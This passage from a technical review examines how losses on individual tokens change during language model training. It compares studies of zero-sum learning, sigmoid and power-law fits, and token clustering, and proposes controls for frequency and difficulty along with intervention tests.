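where Δℓᵢ is the change in the loss on token i between two checkpoints. If four losses change by −3, −1, +1 and +2, the sum is −1 and the absolute changes add up to 7, so D is about 0.86. D is 0 if every loss moves in the same direction and 1 if the changes cancel completely.

The aggregate loss of these models improved quickly for about 5,000 steps, and then the improvement slowed abruptly. Around the slowdown, the average size of a token's change fell from 0.75 to 0.5 nats, while D rose from 0.5 to 0.95. The change in the aggregate loss is the average size multiplied by 1 − D, so that change shrank from about 0.38 nats to 0.025. The losses on individual tokens were still changing a lot, but 47.5% of the total change was now upward. Mircea and colleagues call this zero-sum learning, because the model can hardly improve on some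 tokens without getting worse on others. They trace it mainly to gradients that point in opposite directions.

The two papers explain the opposition differently. Rosenfeld and Risteski attribute the swings to steps that overshoot as the loss surface becomes steeper. Mircea and colleagues found that the surface became flatter around the slowdown, which is evidence against overshooting as the main cause in their models. But they measured the curvature along the weight updates, not along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, and Rosenfeld and Risteski mostly studied image classifiers trained on the full dataset at every step, so each explanation could be right in its own setting.

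Either way, this opposition is another reason not to treat a rise in loss as forgetting. Between the first two checkpoints in the colon example, the loss on "the" rises by 0.74 bits only because the model has learned that line breaks are more common. Chang and colleagues' measure of forgetting would probably include much of this rise.

Some rises in loss are also temporary. When Mircea and colleagues compared checkpoints that were further apart, the changes in loss offset each other less, presumably because many losses had risen and fallen again in between. A study can therefore find more rises with closely spaced checkpoints than with widely spaced ones, even in the same training run.

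Comparing the loss on competing tokens helps explain why it rose. If the loss after colons rises for both line breaks and "the", and stays higher at much later checkpoints, the model has probably lost something it had learned. If it rises for only one of them, the model may just have moved probability to the other.

Frequent rises can also occur in a model that is improving. Mircea and colleagues compared two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, at checkpoints where they had the same aggregate loss. On standard tasks, the smaller model after its slowdown typically outperformed the larger model before or during its slowdown. The smaller model had also trained for longer by then, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of zero-sum learning. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most of the rises are damage.

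Zero-sum learning doesn't rule out real forgetting, though. If a model overwrote one fact while learning another, the losses would also move in opposite directions and D would be just as high. The Wikipedia clusters can't show how often this happens, because POLCA drops tokens with lasting rises in projected loss before clustering.

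## One step per token, or no common shape: two large studies of 2026

POLCA splits each token's loss into many curves, one per direction. Two 2026 studies keep each token's loss curve whole and look for a formula that fits it. Wang and colleagues treat each curve as a single step from one plateau to another and conclude that tokens differ mainly in when the step occurs. *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis*, a study of the OLMo-2 models, finds no obvious common shape, though power laws fit many curves well.

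The disagreement matters for clustering because, if every curve is the same step at a different time, clustering by shape is only an indirect way to sort tokens by when the model learns them.

### Three explanations for a smooth average

Both studies set out to explain why the aggregate loss follows a power law:

L(a) = k × a^−α + E

Here a is the number of training steps, the amount of data, or the size of the model. E is the level that the loss approaches, and k and α are constants. If α is 0.3, ten times as much training halves the distance between the loss and E.

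Wang and colleagues consider three explanations for the power law. It could come from the training process as a whole, from power laws in individual tokens' losses, or from tokens being learned at different times. They favour the third. They argue against the first because a token's curve looks much the same in three independent runs, and against the second because individual curves look like steps.

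The argument against the first explanation is incomplete, because similar curves don't rule out causes that the runs share. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose one such cause. Language models convert logits into probabilities with the softmax function. When the target probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens, softmax and the usual loss together make the gradients shrink as the loss does, so learning slows. In their analysis, the loss eventually falls in proportion to t^(−1/3), where t is training time. Halving the loss then takes eight times as much training, even without any spread in learning times.

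### Fitting a sigmoid to each curve

The formula that Wang and colleagues fit to each token is a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

ℓᵢ(a) ≈ ℓᵢ,post + Δᵢ × [1 − σ(λᵢ(a − τᵢ))], where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

It has four parameters:

- τᵢ is the learning time, the midpoint of the drop.
- λᵢ is the sharpness. The middle 80% of the drop takes about 4.4/λᵢ units of training.
- Δᵢ is the size of the drop. It can be negative, in which case the loss rises.
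- ℓᵢ,post is the plateau after the drop.

Suppose a token's loss drops by 6 bits to a final value of 2 bits, with a sharpness of 1 and a learning time of 10. The loss is 7.96 bits at a = 5, 5 bits at a = 10 and 2.04 bits at a = 15.

The loss falls at a rate of Δᵢλᵢσ(1 − σ), with σ evaluated at the same point as before. Wang and colleagues call this rate the token's learning pulse. It is a symmetric bump centred on τᵢ, with height Δᵢλᵢ/4 and area Δᵢ. In the example, the loss falls fastest at a = 10, by 1.5 bits per unit.

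Some theory supports the choice of a sigmoid. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) uses sigmoids for the emergence of skills in a synthetic parity problem. In the earlier model of two numbers whose product has to be 1, the product p follows an exact sigmoid if the numbers start out equal, because it then grows at the rate 2p(1 − p). But that model has a squared loss. If Liu and colleagues are right about softmax, a real token's loss should keep falling slowly long after the main drop, whereas a sigmoid flattens out exponentially fast.

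Wang and colleagues use the sigmoid formula to extract the main drop from a noisy curve, without claiming that learning is exactly sigmoidal. This is reasonable, but it also smooths the curve very heavily. A sigmoid can fit only one rise or fall, so any other movement counts as noise, whereas Chang and colleagues' smoothed curves have 25 segments and can follow several rises and falls.

The noise is large compared with the drops. The median drop is 0.815, presumably in nats, so the probability of the right token slightly more than doubles. In Mircea and colleagues' smaller models, the loss on a token changed by about 0.5 nats on average between checkpoints after the slowdown, even without any special event. This comparison is rough because the models and checkpoints differ, but many of the fitted steps could be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuation. Wang and colleagues show fifty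 raw curves that look convincingly like steps, but they chose these as "high-signal" examples.

### Adding up the drops

If all tokens had the same pulse, the slope of the aggregate loss would depend only on how many tokens the model was learning at each point. Suppose a model learns all but 26 of 100 tokens. Each learned token's loss falls by 1 bit in the interval before its learning time, 2 bits in the interval that contains it, and 1 bit in the next.

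| Interval | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens with this learning time | 0 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Fall in average loss (bits) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The second row is a smoothed version of the first. In interval 3, for example, the 40 tokens from interval 2 lose 1 bit each, the 20 from interval 3 lose 2 bits each, and the 10 from interval 4 lose 1 bit each, for a total of 90 bits, or 0.90 per token.

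Wang and colleagues do the same with real tokens. They shift every pulse so that its centre is at zero, average all of them into one shared pulse, and combine it with the measured distribution of learning times. The slope of a power law with α = 0.3 becomes about 20 times shallower when training is ten times as long, so about 20 times fewer tokens per step should be learned at that point. The measured distribution falls off roughly as a power law, and the reconstructed slope follows the real one closely.

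They repeat the analysis with three different horizontal axes:

| What varies | Parameters | Training tokens | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 1.5 billion | 300 billion | One, plus two for comparison |
| Amount of data | 290 million | 1 to 35 billion | 50 |
| Model size | About 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion each | 60 |

No model had both 6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The training text mixed Chinese, English, mathematics and code.

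Only the first axis gives loss curves in the sense used here, because the other two combine separately trained networks. Wang and colleagues also tuned the training settings for each amount of data and each model size. On the third axis, a token's "learning time" is a model size, much like the size at which a token's loss drops across the seven Pythia models that Michaud and colleagues studied.

Wang and colleagues report that the reconstruction fits the slope of the validation loss with an R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.955 and 0.988 in four dense models with 19 million parameters, across three data mixtures and two tokenizers. In a dense model every token uses all the weights, unlike in the mixture-of-experts models used for the data and model-size axes.

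This R² is for the slope of the average, not for the sigmoid fits to single tokens. A slope that starts steep and flattens also makes a high R² easy to get. Take a slope proportional to a^−1.3 at a = 1, 2, …, 8, and a reconstruction that is perfect for the first four points but twice too high for the last four. R² is still 0.95, because nearly all the variance is at the start. (Comparing logarithms of the slopes would be a stricter test.)

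### Different shapes can give the same slope

The reconstruction could be perfect even if the tokens didn't share a shape. In the example with 100 tokens, half of the tokens at each learning time could lose all 4 bits within one interval, while the other half lose 2 bits in the interval before it, none during it, and 2 bits in the interval after. The average pulse would still be 1, 2, 1, so every number in the table would stay the same, but no token would have that pulse.

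The reconstruction works only if tokens learned early and late have the same average pulse, and Wang and colleagues have evidence that they do. On an artificial arithmetic task, the size and sharpness of the drop vary between tokens, but neither changes much with learning time. On real text, they sort tokens into 40 groups by learning time and find that the groups' average pulses look alike. So their explanation of the aggregate loss can hold even if individual curves vary a great deal, and clustering depends on that variation.

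They also compare seven kinds of text. The median drop in each is within 5% of the overall median, and the median sharpness ranges from 0.84 to 1.14 times the overall median. Code has the largest and sharpest drops. The average pulse for mathematics has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the overall average pulse, and the similarity for each of the other six kinds is 1.000.

These similarities are close to guaranteed, so they are not decisive. Every fitted pulse is a symmetric bump with a single peak, and Wang and colleagues put all the peaks in the same place, so an average of the pulses is also a symmetric bump with a single peak. Cosine similarity ignores height, which leaves only two ways for the averages to differ: how wide they are and how quickly their sides fall away.

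It is somewhat sensitive to width. Two sigmoid pulses have a cosine similarity of 0.91 if one is twice as sharp as the other, and about 0.72 if it is four times as sharp. The result therefore counts against the idea that, say, code is learned abruptly and general text gradually. But if half the tokens in every kind of text had pulses four times as sharp as the other half, the averages would still match perfectly and the claim of a shared shape would be false.

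The averages match more closely than the medians would suggest. The median sharpness for English knowledge text is 0.844 times the overall median. Two single pulses with that sharpness ratio have a similarity of about 0.994, while the averages have a similarity of 1.000. Sharp drops produce tall pulses, so a minority of sharply learned tokens may dominate every average.

Using the raw losses instead of the fitted curves wouldn't fully solve the problem. Even if the curves contain only noise, lining them up at their steepest fall and averaging them will produce a drop in the middle. A convincing test would have to compare single tokens and include artificial curves with no step.

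### If only the timing differs

If all tokens did share one pulse shape, a token's curve would depend only on its learning time, the size of its drop and its final level. Scaling each curve to 0–1 would remove the last two, so a clustering algorithm could group tokens only by learning time.

There would also be no natural place to divide the tokens, because the measured learning times form a continuous distribution that thins out over training. K-means would split it into however many clusters the user asked for. HDBSCAN might find one large early group and treat many late tokens as outliers. Without gaps or extra peaks in the distribution, a boundary between clusters wouldn't mark any event in the network.

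Sorting by learning time would still produce groups with recognizable contents. Wang and colleagues find that average learning time depends on three things:

- **Kind of text.** The model learns tokens from books, papers and general web pages earliest, mathematics and knowledge-oriented text later, and reasoning, question answering and code last. Chinese tokens come slightly later than English ones.
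- **Frequency.** Rare tokens come later, with small irregularities.
- **Context.** They measure how many preceding tokens the model needs to get 90% of the predictive performance it has with the full context. Average learning time rises steadily with this number, up to and beyond 256 tokens.

A late cluster could therefore contain code, rare words and words that depend on text hundreds of tokens earlier, and there is little reason to think that one mechanism predicts all of them.

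The three trends may also overlap. Code contains many unusual tokens and long-range references, so frequency and context could partly explain why it is learned late. Wang and colleagues plot each trend separately and show only averages, whereas Chang and colleagues use regressions that include several properties of individual tokens together.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) also supports the trend for context. It uses two measurements of the text to predict how fast the aggregate loss falls. The first is how much each additional token of context reduces uncertainty about the next token, and the second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance. The predictions agree well with the learning curves of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on children's stories and Wikipedia text. Weak correlations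 take more data to detect, so it makes sense that models would learn to use distant context later.

### The slowest thing to learn

Wang and colleagues also have a theory of why learning times spread out as they do. They assume that a token depends on a set of regularities, which can be anything from a common word pair to a rule of algebra, and that

learning time of a token ≈ the latest learning time among the regularities it needs

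Under this assumption, a shared learning time is poor evidence of a shared mechanism. Here are three invented tokens, with the step at which the model learns each regularity:

| Token | Needs | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| A | Word pairs (500), copying (5,000) | 5,000 |
| B | Word pairs (500), a rule of punctuation (5,000) | 5,000 |
| C | Copying (5,000), a rare fact (40,000) | 40,000 |

A and B have the same learning time, but predicting them relies on different regularities. A and C both need copying, and removing the model's induction heads should harm both predictions. But their learning times are 35,000 steps apart, so sorting by learning time wrongly groups A with B instead of C.

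The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the sigmoids. If copying lowers the loss on C by 6 bits and the rare fact lowers it by another bit, the best-fitting sigmoid will probably be centred near step 5,000, where the larger drop is, but the learning time under the theory is step 40,000. The two agree only if the last regularity learned also causes the largest drop, or if the prediction doesn't improve until the model has learned every regularity.

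The rest of the theory has a gap. Wang and colleagues assume that regularities come in levels, and that from one level to the next the number of regularities grows by a factor a, each one becomes rarer by a factor q, and the time to learn it grows by a factor s. They infer that learning times must have a long tail. But with a = 3 and s = 2, each level has more regularities per unit of training time than the one before, so the distribution rises instead of thinning out. It thins out, as they measured, only if one counts tokens instead of regularities. With q = 4, the share of tokens that use a level falls to 3/4 of the previous level's share while the learning time doubles, so the number of tokens per unit of time falls to 3/8 of its previous value. The gap is easy to repair, but the repair shows that the argument depends on frequency.

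### Equally common problems with different learning times

Wang and colleagues tried to separate difficulty from frequency with an artificial arithmetic task. They trained an eight-layer transformer on expressions using addition, subtraction and multiplication, with answers from 0 to 22. The expressions had ten lengths, all equally common, and only the answer counted toward the loss.

The model learned the lengths strictly from shortest to longest, so the frequency of each category can't explain the order here. The aggregate loss fell almost in a straight line, without the power law seen on real text, which supports the idea that the distribution of difficulty determines the shape of the average loss curve.

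Individual expressions still differ in frequency. If length 1 means one operation, there are only 3 × 23² = 1,587 expressions of that length for 5.1 million training examples. Each would appear more than 3,000 times, while long expressions would rarely repeat. Memorizing answers might be enough for the shortest expressions but not for the longest, so two tokens learned at different times could also depend on different mechanisms.

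In a second run, the frequency of expressions was roughly proportional to 1/length², so expressions of length 1 made up about 65% of the training data and those of length 10 less than 1%. Wang and colleagues compared the order in which the two models learned 5,955 test problems and found a correlation of 0.87. (The other 4,045 had no learning time within the observed period in at least one run.) The order was less consistent among the problems learned late. On this task, tokens are learned in largely the same order even when the frequencies of their categories change greatly, so difficulty must have a strong influence apart from frequency.

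### Training more on what the model is about to learn

Learning times can also help choose training data. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 290 million parameters and estimated learning times for a billion candidate tokens. They scored each text sample by the share of its tokens with learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800, then resumed training at step 2,000 with more of the high-scoring samples and fewer of the low-scoring ones. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original data.

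This shows that the learning times contain useful information, but not that tokens are learned in steps. A sample would also score high if its tokens' losses fell a lot between steps 2,000 and 3,800, whatever the shape of the fall. Ranking samples by that difference in loss would be a good control. As with Rho-1, the success of a selection method doesn't validate the description of loss curves that inspired it.

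A second experiment got a similar gain without sigmoids. Wang and colleagues fitted a power law to the loss of each text sample, predicted which samples would improve most next, and updated the training mixture as the model learned. With this method, the model reached a given loss about 1.12 times as fast. Power laws for samples are compatible with sigmoids for tokens, since a sample's loss is an average over many tokens.

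The arithmetic task allowed a more detailed version of the experiment. Wang and colleagues divided the training problems into 100 groups by when the model learned them, and resumed training from three checkpoints. In each test, they shifted 10 percentage points of the training mixture away from problems the model had learned very early and toward one of these groups.

The best groups were always close to what the model was learning at the time: groups 25 to 30 at step 100,000, 50 to 60 at step 200,000, and 70 to 90 at step 300,000. Groups far behind or far ahead of the model made little difference. With the best group, the model reached its target loss 2.3, 3.4 and 5.6 times as fast from the three checkpoints, respectively. The drops on test problems came earlier but were no steeper.

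This is closer to a test of shared mechanisms than anything in the real-text experiments. The training and test problems came from separate sets, so extra practice on some problems made the model learn others sooner, which means something must transfer between them. But all the problems use the same three operations, so transfer was likely anyway. A similar test on real text would give a model extra training on half of the tokens in a cluster and check whether the other half improve sooner than tokens outside the cluster with the same learning time. Wang and colleagues' experiment on real text can't test this because it reweights whole samples and measures the overall loss.

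Some of their results complicate the idea of a fixed learning time. When they replaced the answers to some of the problems the model had learned early with random wrong ones, the model forgot what it had learned about similar test problems, and the validation loss jumped. Doing the same to problems the model hadn't yet learned changed almost nothing. A drop in the loss is therefore not permanent, and to keep what it has learned, the model needs to keep seeing correct examples, or at least not see wrong ones.

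### Power laws in OLMo-2

*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* describes training OLMo-2 models on several amounts of data. Losses on single tokens were often noisy and varied widely in shape. Power laws fitted to these losses usually implied a falling loss and were good approximations for a substantial fraction of tokens. The clear power law of the aggregate loss appeared only after averaging over enough tokens.

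Both studies find that tokens behave very differently, that their loss curves are noisy, and that the smooth aggregate law doesn't describe individual tokens. They disagree about whether the curves share a simpler shape apart from the noise.

Part of the disagreement may come from the horizontal axis. The sigmoid above is a function of a itself. If the same sigmoid is drawn against the logarithm of a, the part of the drop that remains is

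1 / (1 + (a/τ)^λ)

Long after the learning time, the fraction of the drop that is left is almost exactly (τ/a)^λ, a power law. With λ = 1, a tenth of the drop is left at about ten times the learning time and a hundredth at about a hundred times. Such a curve would look like a step on a logarithmic axis, but like a power law to a researcher who starts measuring after the drop.

The choice of axis also determines what "the same shape" means. If curves match after a shift along an ordinary axis, early and late drops take the same number of steps, whereas on a logarithmic axis a drop that comes ten times later also takes ten times as long. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* rescales the data axis for models with different context lengths, and their learning curves match in this second way. Those curves average over many tokens, so they don't refute Wang and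 colleagues' claim about single tokens, but they are a reason to try both axes.

The timing of checkpoints matters for a similar reason. A power law has no upper plateau, so it differs most from a sigmoid early in the curve. If the first checkpoint comes after the plateau, many smooth formulas will fit the falling part that remains. A sigmoid can imitate such a curve by placing its plateau implausibly high, as happened when Chang and Bergen fitted the word "for". Studies that train separate models on different amounts of data face another complication, because lowering the learning rate at the end of each run can reduce the loss on many tokens at once. Wang and colleagues avoided this in their long run by keeping the learning rate constant after the initial rise.

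The standard for a good fit matters at least as much. A power law with an exponent near zero is a flat line, so it fits tokens that the model never learns and tokens that it learned before the first checkpoint. Counting these as power-law tokens would be weak evidence about how learning happens. A sigmoid with a drop near zero is also flat, and its extra parameter makes it more flexible. A small error or a good match after averaging is therefore not enough to determine which formula describes the tokens whose loss changes.

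We can learn little about the shapes of individual tokens' loss curves from their average. If each token's loss has independent noise of 0.5 nats, the average over 10,000 tokens has noise of only 0.005 nats, so the average curve would look smooth whether the tokens followed steps, power laws or a mixture of both.

### A test on the released curves

Wang and colleagues have released a million of their loss curves and their fitting code, so researchers can compare the formulas on the same tokens, with the same checkpoints and noise.

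One would first set aside the tokens whose overall change in loss is no larger than its fluctuations. One would then fit five candidate curves to the loss of each remaining token: a flat line, a power law with a floor, a sigmoid against steps, a sigmoid against the logarithm of steps, and a curve with two drops. One should fit them to only some of the checkpoints and choose the curve with the lowest error on the rest, so that extra flexibility alone gives a formula no advantage. The withheld checkpoints should ideally cover long stretches of training, because neighbouring checkpoints can share the same fluctuation.

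The period after the main drop is the most useful to withhold. Suppose a token's loss is still 1 nat above its final level at step 10,000. If it follows the power law of Liu and colleagues, it should be about 0.5 nats above that level at step 80,000, whereas a loss that follows a sharp sigmoid against steps should have been flat for most of that time. The difference is about as large as the noise at a single checkpoint, but dozens of later checkpoints should be enough to detect it.

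The same procedure should be run on artificial curves, made by adding realistic noise to known steps and power laws. If it misclassifies a third of the artificial power laws as sigmoids, finding that most real tokens follow sigmoids would mean much less.

Testing whether the tokens share one shape requires a separate comparison between runs. If only noise remains after subtracting the best sigmoid from each curve, the remainder should not be similar in another run. This comparison would need a repeated run with curves for the same tokens as the released ones. Chang and colleagues found peaks and dips that recurred across five runs, which suggests that a single step leaves out something real about many tokens, although they didn't fit sigmoids and their models were much smaller.

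If these leftovers recur, one could cluster tokens by them after aligning the curves by learning time. Clusters that reappear in other runs would show that shape contains information beyond when the main drop happens. If no such clusters appear, grouping tokens by their whole loss curves can't do better than sorting them by learning time, drop size and final loss.

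## How to tell a shared mechanism from shared frequency and difficulty

Tokens may cluster together in every training run only because they have similar frequency and difficulty, which barely change between runs on the same text. To distinguish this from a shared mechanism, a study needs labels to check the clusters against, a control for frequency, repeated runs, and an intervention on the mechanism.

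The table compares the main studies on these points. The last row is included for contrast because, in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) clustered attention heads instead of tokens.

| Study | What it grouped | By what | True labels | Frequency control | Repeated runs | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
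| Olsson and colleagues | Nothing, but followed a known mechanism | Losses on 10,000 tokens | Induction heads, from a separate test | Same text when the bump moved | 34 different models | Removed heads, moved the bump |
| Xia and colleagues | Tokens | Slope of perplexity | None | None | Six model sizes | None |
| Lin and colleagues | Tokens | Slope and final level of loss | None | None | One run | On the training data |
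| Chang and colleagues | Nothing, but scored each token | Five measures of the surprisal curve | None | Regression | Five | None |
| Michaud and colleagues | Tokens | Gradient at one checkpoint | Synthetic problem only | None | One checkpoint | None |
| Kangaslahti and colleagues, addition | Tokens | Exact and projected loss | Digits and carries | Built into the task | One run | None |
| Kangaslahti and colleagues, Wikipedia | Tokens | Exact and projected loss | None | None | One run | None |
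| Wang and colleagues (2026) | Tokens | Fitted learning time | None for real text | Averages only | Three | On the training data |
| Wang, Hoogland and colleagues | Attention heads | Complexity of each head | Head types | Does not apply | Four | Ablation |

No token study in the table has all four. Two related studies each include one that is missing, though neither grouped tokens by their loss curves. Şahin and colleagues suppressed copying during training and checked the effect on tokens that copying can't predict, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* compared its groups with random ones.

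The studies agree that losses on individual tokens often jump while the average declines smoothly, and that common tokens usually improve first. They differ in whether they compare curves by the direction of the trend, the level of the loss or the time of the main drop.

### Two ways the inference fails

Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that clustering can group tokens that use different mechanisms if those mechanisms develop at the same time. Differences in frequency can also split tokens that use the same mechanism into several clusters.

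An invented example shows both. Induction heads form between the second and third of five checkpoints, and copying helps with three of these four tokens. The losses are in bits:

| Token | Does copying help? | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare name, repeated from earlier in the passage | Yes | 14 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Common word, repeated | Yes | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| End of a common word pair, repeated | Yes | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
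| Rare word at the end of a stock phrase, not repeated | No | 13 | 13 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Grouping by mechanism would put the first three tokens together. But on the raw losses, the rare name's curve is closest to the stock phrase's, at a distance of 2.2, and is 11.3 away from the repeated common word's. Clustering into two groups would separate rare tokens from common ones.

Scaling each curve to 0–1 groups the rare name with the common word, but it also makes the stock phrase's curve identical to theirs. The word pair is now on its own because the model stored it before learning to copy. Neither treatment recovers the right groups.

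Ablation would distinguish a shared mechanism from shared frequency and difficulty, with some care. Suppose that without induction heads, each of the three repeated tokens would have stayed at its loss from the second checkpoint. Removing the heads at the end of training then raises the loss by 11 bits on the name, 3 on the common word and 1 on the word pair, and leaves the stock phrase unchanged. The size of the increase still depends on frequency, so clustering tokens by size could separate the three repeated tokens again. The relevant test is whether the loss increases by more than the noise.

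How much frequency separates tokens that share a mechanism also depends on the mechanism. Copying works for any pair of tokens once the heads exist, so the losses on copied tokens should at least drop at about the same time. A circuit that stores word pairs has to learn each pair from examples of that pair, so the tokens that depend on it would improve in order of frequency, and clustering their loss curves would group them by frequency.

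### Progress during a plateau

Many loss curves have long flat stretches, which reveal little about what the network is learning. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) examines small models during such stretches. In the main task, the model receives 16 numbers from 1 to 16. It has to repeat the first number, then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, subtracting 17 from any sum of 17 or more. For an input that starts 5, 9, 14, the output starts 5, 14, 6.

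A model with a single attention head quickly learned to copy the first number. The overall loss then plateaued until the model suddenly learned the sums.

The researchers knew which inputs each output depends on, so they could measure the share of attention that went to the right positions. This share rose from near 0 to almost 0.8 during training, much more gradually than the loss fell. Between steps 50 and 150, it rose noticeably while the loss barely changed.

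They then multiplied the attention to the right positions by 10 from the start of training, which made the model learn the task sooner. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 delayed learning. In another test, they set the embedding and attention weights to their final values before training and trained only the rest. This almost eliminated the plateau. Doing the same with the MLP weights instead made little difference.

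So two tokens' losses can be equally flat while the mechanism behind a later drop is already developing for one token and nothing relevant is happening for the other. Their matching curves during this period are no evidence that the tokens have anything in common inside the network.

Flat stretches can also make curves look more alike than they are. Suppose one token's loss drops after 60 of 100 checkpoints and another's drops after 70. Scaled to 0–1, the two curves agree at 90 checkpoints and have a correlation of 0.80, even though the drops may be far apart in training. Comparing changes in loss avoids this but gives more weight to noise.

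These experiments used small models and artificial tasks. Gopalani and Hu also found signs of the early phase in real language models, whose internal representations of different tokens become nearly parallel. In OLMo-2-7B, the average cosine similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. But they did not measure progress in attention in these models, which would be hard because nobody knows the right attention pattern for ordinary text.

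### Removing frequency from the curves

A test of token clusters could start by removing what simple properties of the text predict. Chang and colleagues used regressions to predict summary scores, such as the age of acquisition. For clustering, one would instead predict the loss itself, with a separate regression at each checkpoint t:

ℓᵢ(t) = b₀(t) + b₁(t)fᵢ + b₂(t)pᵢ + b₃(t)cᵢ + rᵢ(t)

Here fᵢ is the log of the token's frequency, pᵢ is the log of its 5-gram probability, and cᵢ is the log of the number of tokens before it. The remainder rᵢ(t) is the part of the loss that these properties don't predict. The test would cluster the curves of these remainders.

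Context length has only a small effect, but it is easy to control for. Chang and colleagues found that tokens with longer contexts reach lower surprisal, but take longer to learn and fluctuate more. Two groups of tokens with the same frequencies could therefore have different curves because one group's tokens appear later in their passages.

A linear regression can't remove every effect of frequency. For example, ten classes of tokens might be evenly spaced by the logarithm of their frequency, with a loss halfway through training of 2 bits on the five more common classes and 8 bits on the five rarer ones. Frequency completely determines the loss, but the best-fitting line leaves residuals of about −2.5 bits for the least common of the first five classes and +2.5 bits for the most common of the other five. Clustering the residuals could then separate these two classes as if something other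 than frequency distinguished them.

The regression can also remove too much, because a token's frequency partly predicts which mechanism the model needs for it. So a cluster that disappears after the regression could still reflect a real mechanism.

### An invented cluster and its matched tokens

Comparing each cluster with similar tokens from outside it avoids assuming a straight line. One would match each token in the cluster with an outside token that has nearly the same frequency, 5-gram probability and context length. It would also make sense to match whole words with whole words and word endings with word endings, because Chang and colleagues found that the two kinds have different curves.

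Here is an invented example. In one cluster, 60% of the tokens complete a pattern that appeared earlier in the passage. Only 20% of all test tokens do, so this property is three times as common in the cluster as in the whole sample. That looks like good evidence for induction heads. But among the matched tokens, the share is 50%:

| Comparison group | Share that repeats an earlier pattern | Enrichment of the cluster |
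|---|---|---|
| All test tokens | 20% | 60 / 20 = 3 |
| Matched tokens | 50% | 60 / 50 = 1.2 |

The cluster is 40 percentage points above the whole sample, and the matched tokens account for 30 of those points. Most of the enrichment comes from the kinds of tokens in the cluster, such as rare names, which are often repeated.

The remaining 10 points could be due to chance. If the cluster and the matched group have 300 tokens each, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, and a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 75 comparisons. A study that checks five properties in each of 30 clusters makes 150 comparisons, so about two such gaps would be expected even if the clusters were meaningless. Tokens from the same passage also aren't independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

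An enrichment of 1.2 doesn't rule out copying, though. The model might predict the repeated tokens in both groups by copying, and the clustering might have split those tokens between the groups. The comparison only shows that repetition does little to distinguish this cluster from similar tokens.

Difficulty is harder to match than frequency. The same model's final loss would be a circular measure of difficulty, because the mechanism helps determine that loss. A better measure would be the loss of a model that can't have the mechanism. For copying, an ordinary one-layer model would work, since it can't form induction heads. One would match tokens with equal loss in this model, then check whether their losses differ in the deeper model.

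Matching tokens on how much context their predictions need would be a mistake, even though Wang and colleagues found that tokens that need more context are learned later. Some predictions need a lot of context because they involve copying a name from far back in the passage, so matching on this property could remove the difference the test is meant to detect.

### Repeating the clustering

The next check is whether the same tokens cluster together in another training run. One way to measure this is to take pairs of tokens that share a cluster in the first run and count how many also share one in the second.

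Some pairs of tokens will share a cluster by chance. If three clusters contain 50%, 30% and 20% of the tokens, two random tokens share a cluster with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. An agreement of 38% would then be no better than chance, and 69% would be halfway between chance and perfect agreement. HDBSCAN results also need to include the number of tokens that were outliers in either run, because excluding those tokens can inflate the agreement.

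Repeated runs can't rule out frequency as the explanation for a cluster, so the matched comparison has to come first. Changing the training data would be more informative. If a cluster's tokens still improve together after some of them become ten times rarer, equal frequency can't explain the cluster.

Running these tests on large models takes a lot of computing. The part of Wang and colleagues' study that tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model across training steps took the equivalent of 133 days on a single A100 graphics processor. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained far smaller models, so their experiments should be easy to repeat with several seeds.

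A cluster should also persist under reasonable changes to the method. One can compare the clusters produced from raw losses, scaled losses and changes in loss, and vary the number of clusters or the minimum cluster size. If scaling breaks up a cluster, its members probably had little in common besides their level of loss. A cluster that appears only with 12 groups and one choice of scaling is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

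### Moving the mechanism

To show that a prediction depends on a particular part of the network, one has to change that part, which none of these checks does. Olsson and colleagues made induction heads easier to form, and the bump in the loss curve came earlier on the same text. One could test a token cluster by making the same change and comparing when the cluster's losses drop in the ordinary and modified models.

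The matched tokens are needed here too, because a modification may speed up learning in general. Suppose the cluster and its matched tokens both have an average learning time of 3 billion training tokens in the ordinary model. In the modified model, the cluster's average is 2.2 billion and the matched tokens' is 2.9 billion. The general speed-up explains only 0.1 billion of the cluster's shift, leaving 0.7 billion that is specific to the cluster. (These numbers are invented.)

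| Cluster moves? | Matched tokens move? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The cluster depends on the mechanism |
| Yes | Yes | Learning sped up in general, or both groups use the mechanism |
| No | No | The cluster doesn't depend on the mechanism, or depends on something slower as well |

When both groups move, it helps to split each into repeated and unrepeated tokens. If all the repeated tokens move and none of the others do, the tokens that benefit are the ones copying can predict, whichever cluster they are in. A token's cluster then adds no information beyond whether the token is a repeat.

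The change should affect as little else as possible. Changing the batch size also shifts when induction heads form, but it may well shift when stock phrases are learned too. Gopalani and Hu's method of scaling the attention to the right positions is more precise, but it requires knowing those positions, as we do for copying. In ordinary text, we could strengthen attention to the token that followed the current token earlier in the passage, then check which losses drop sooner.

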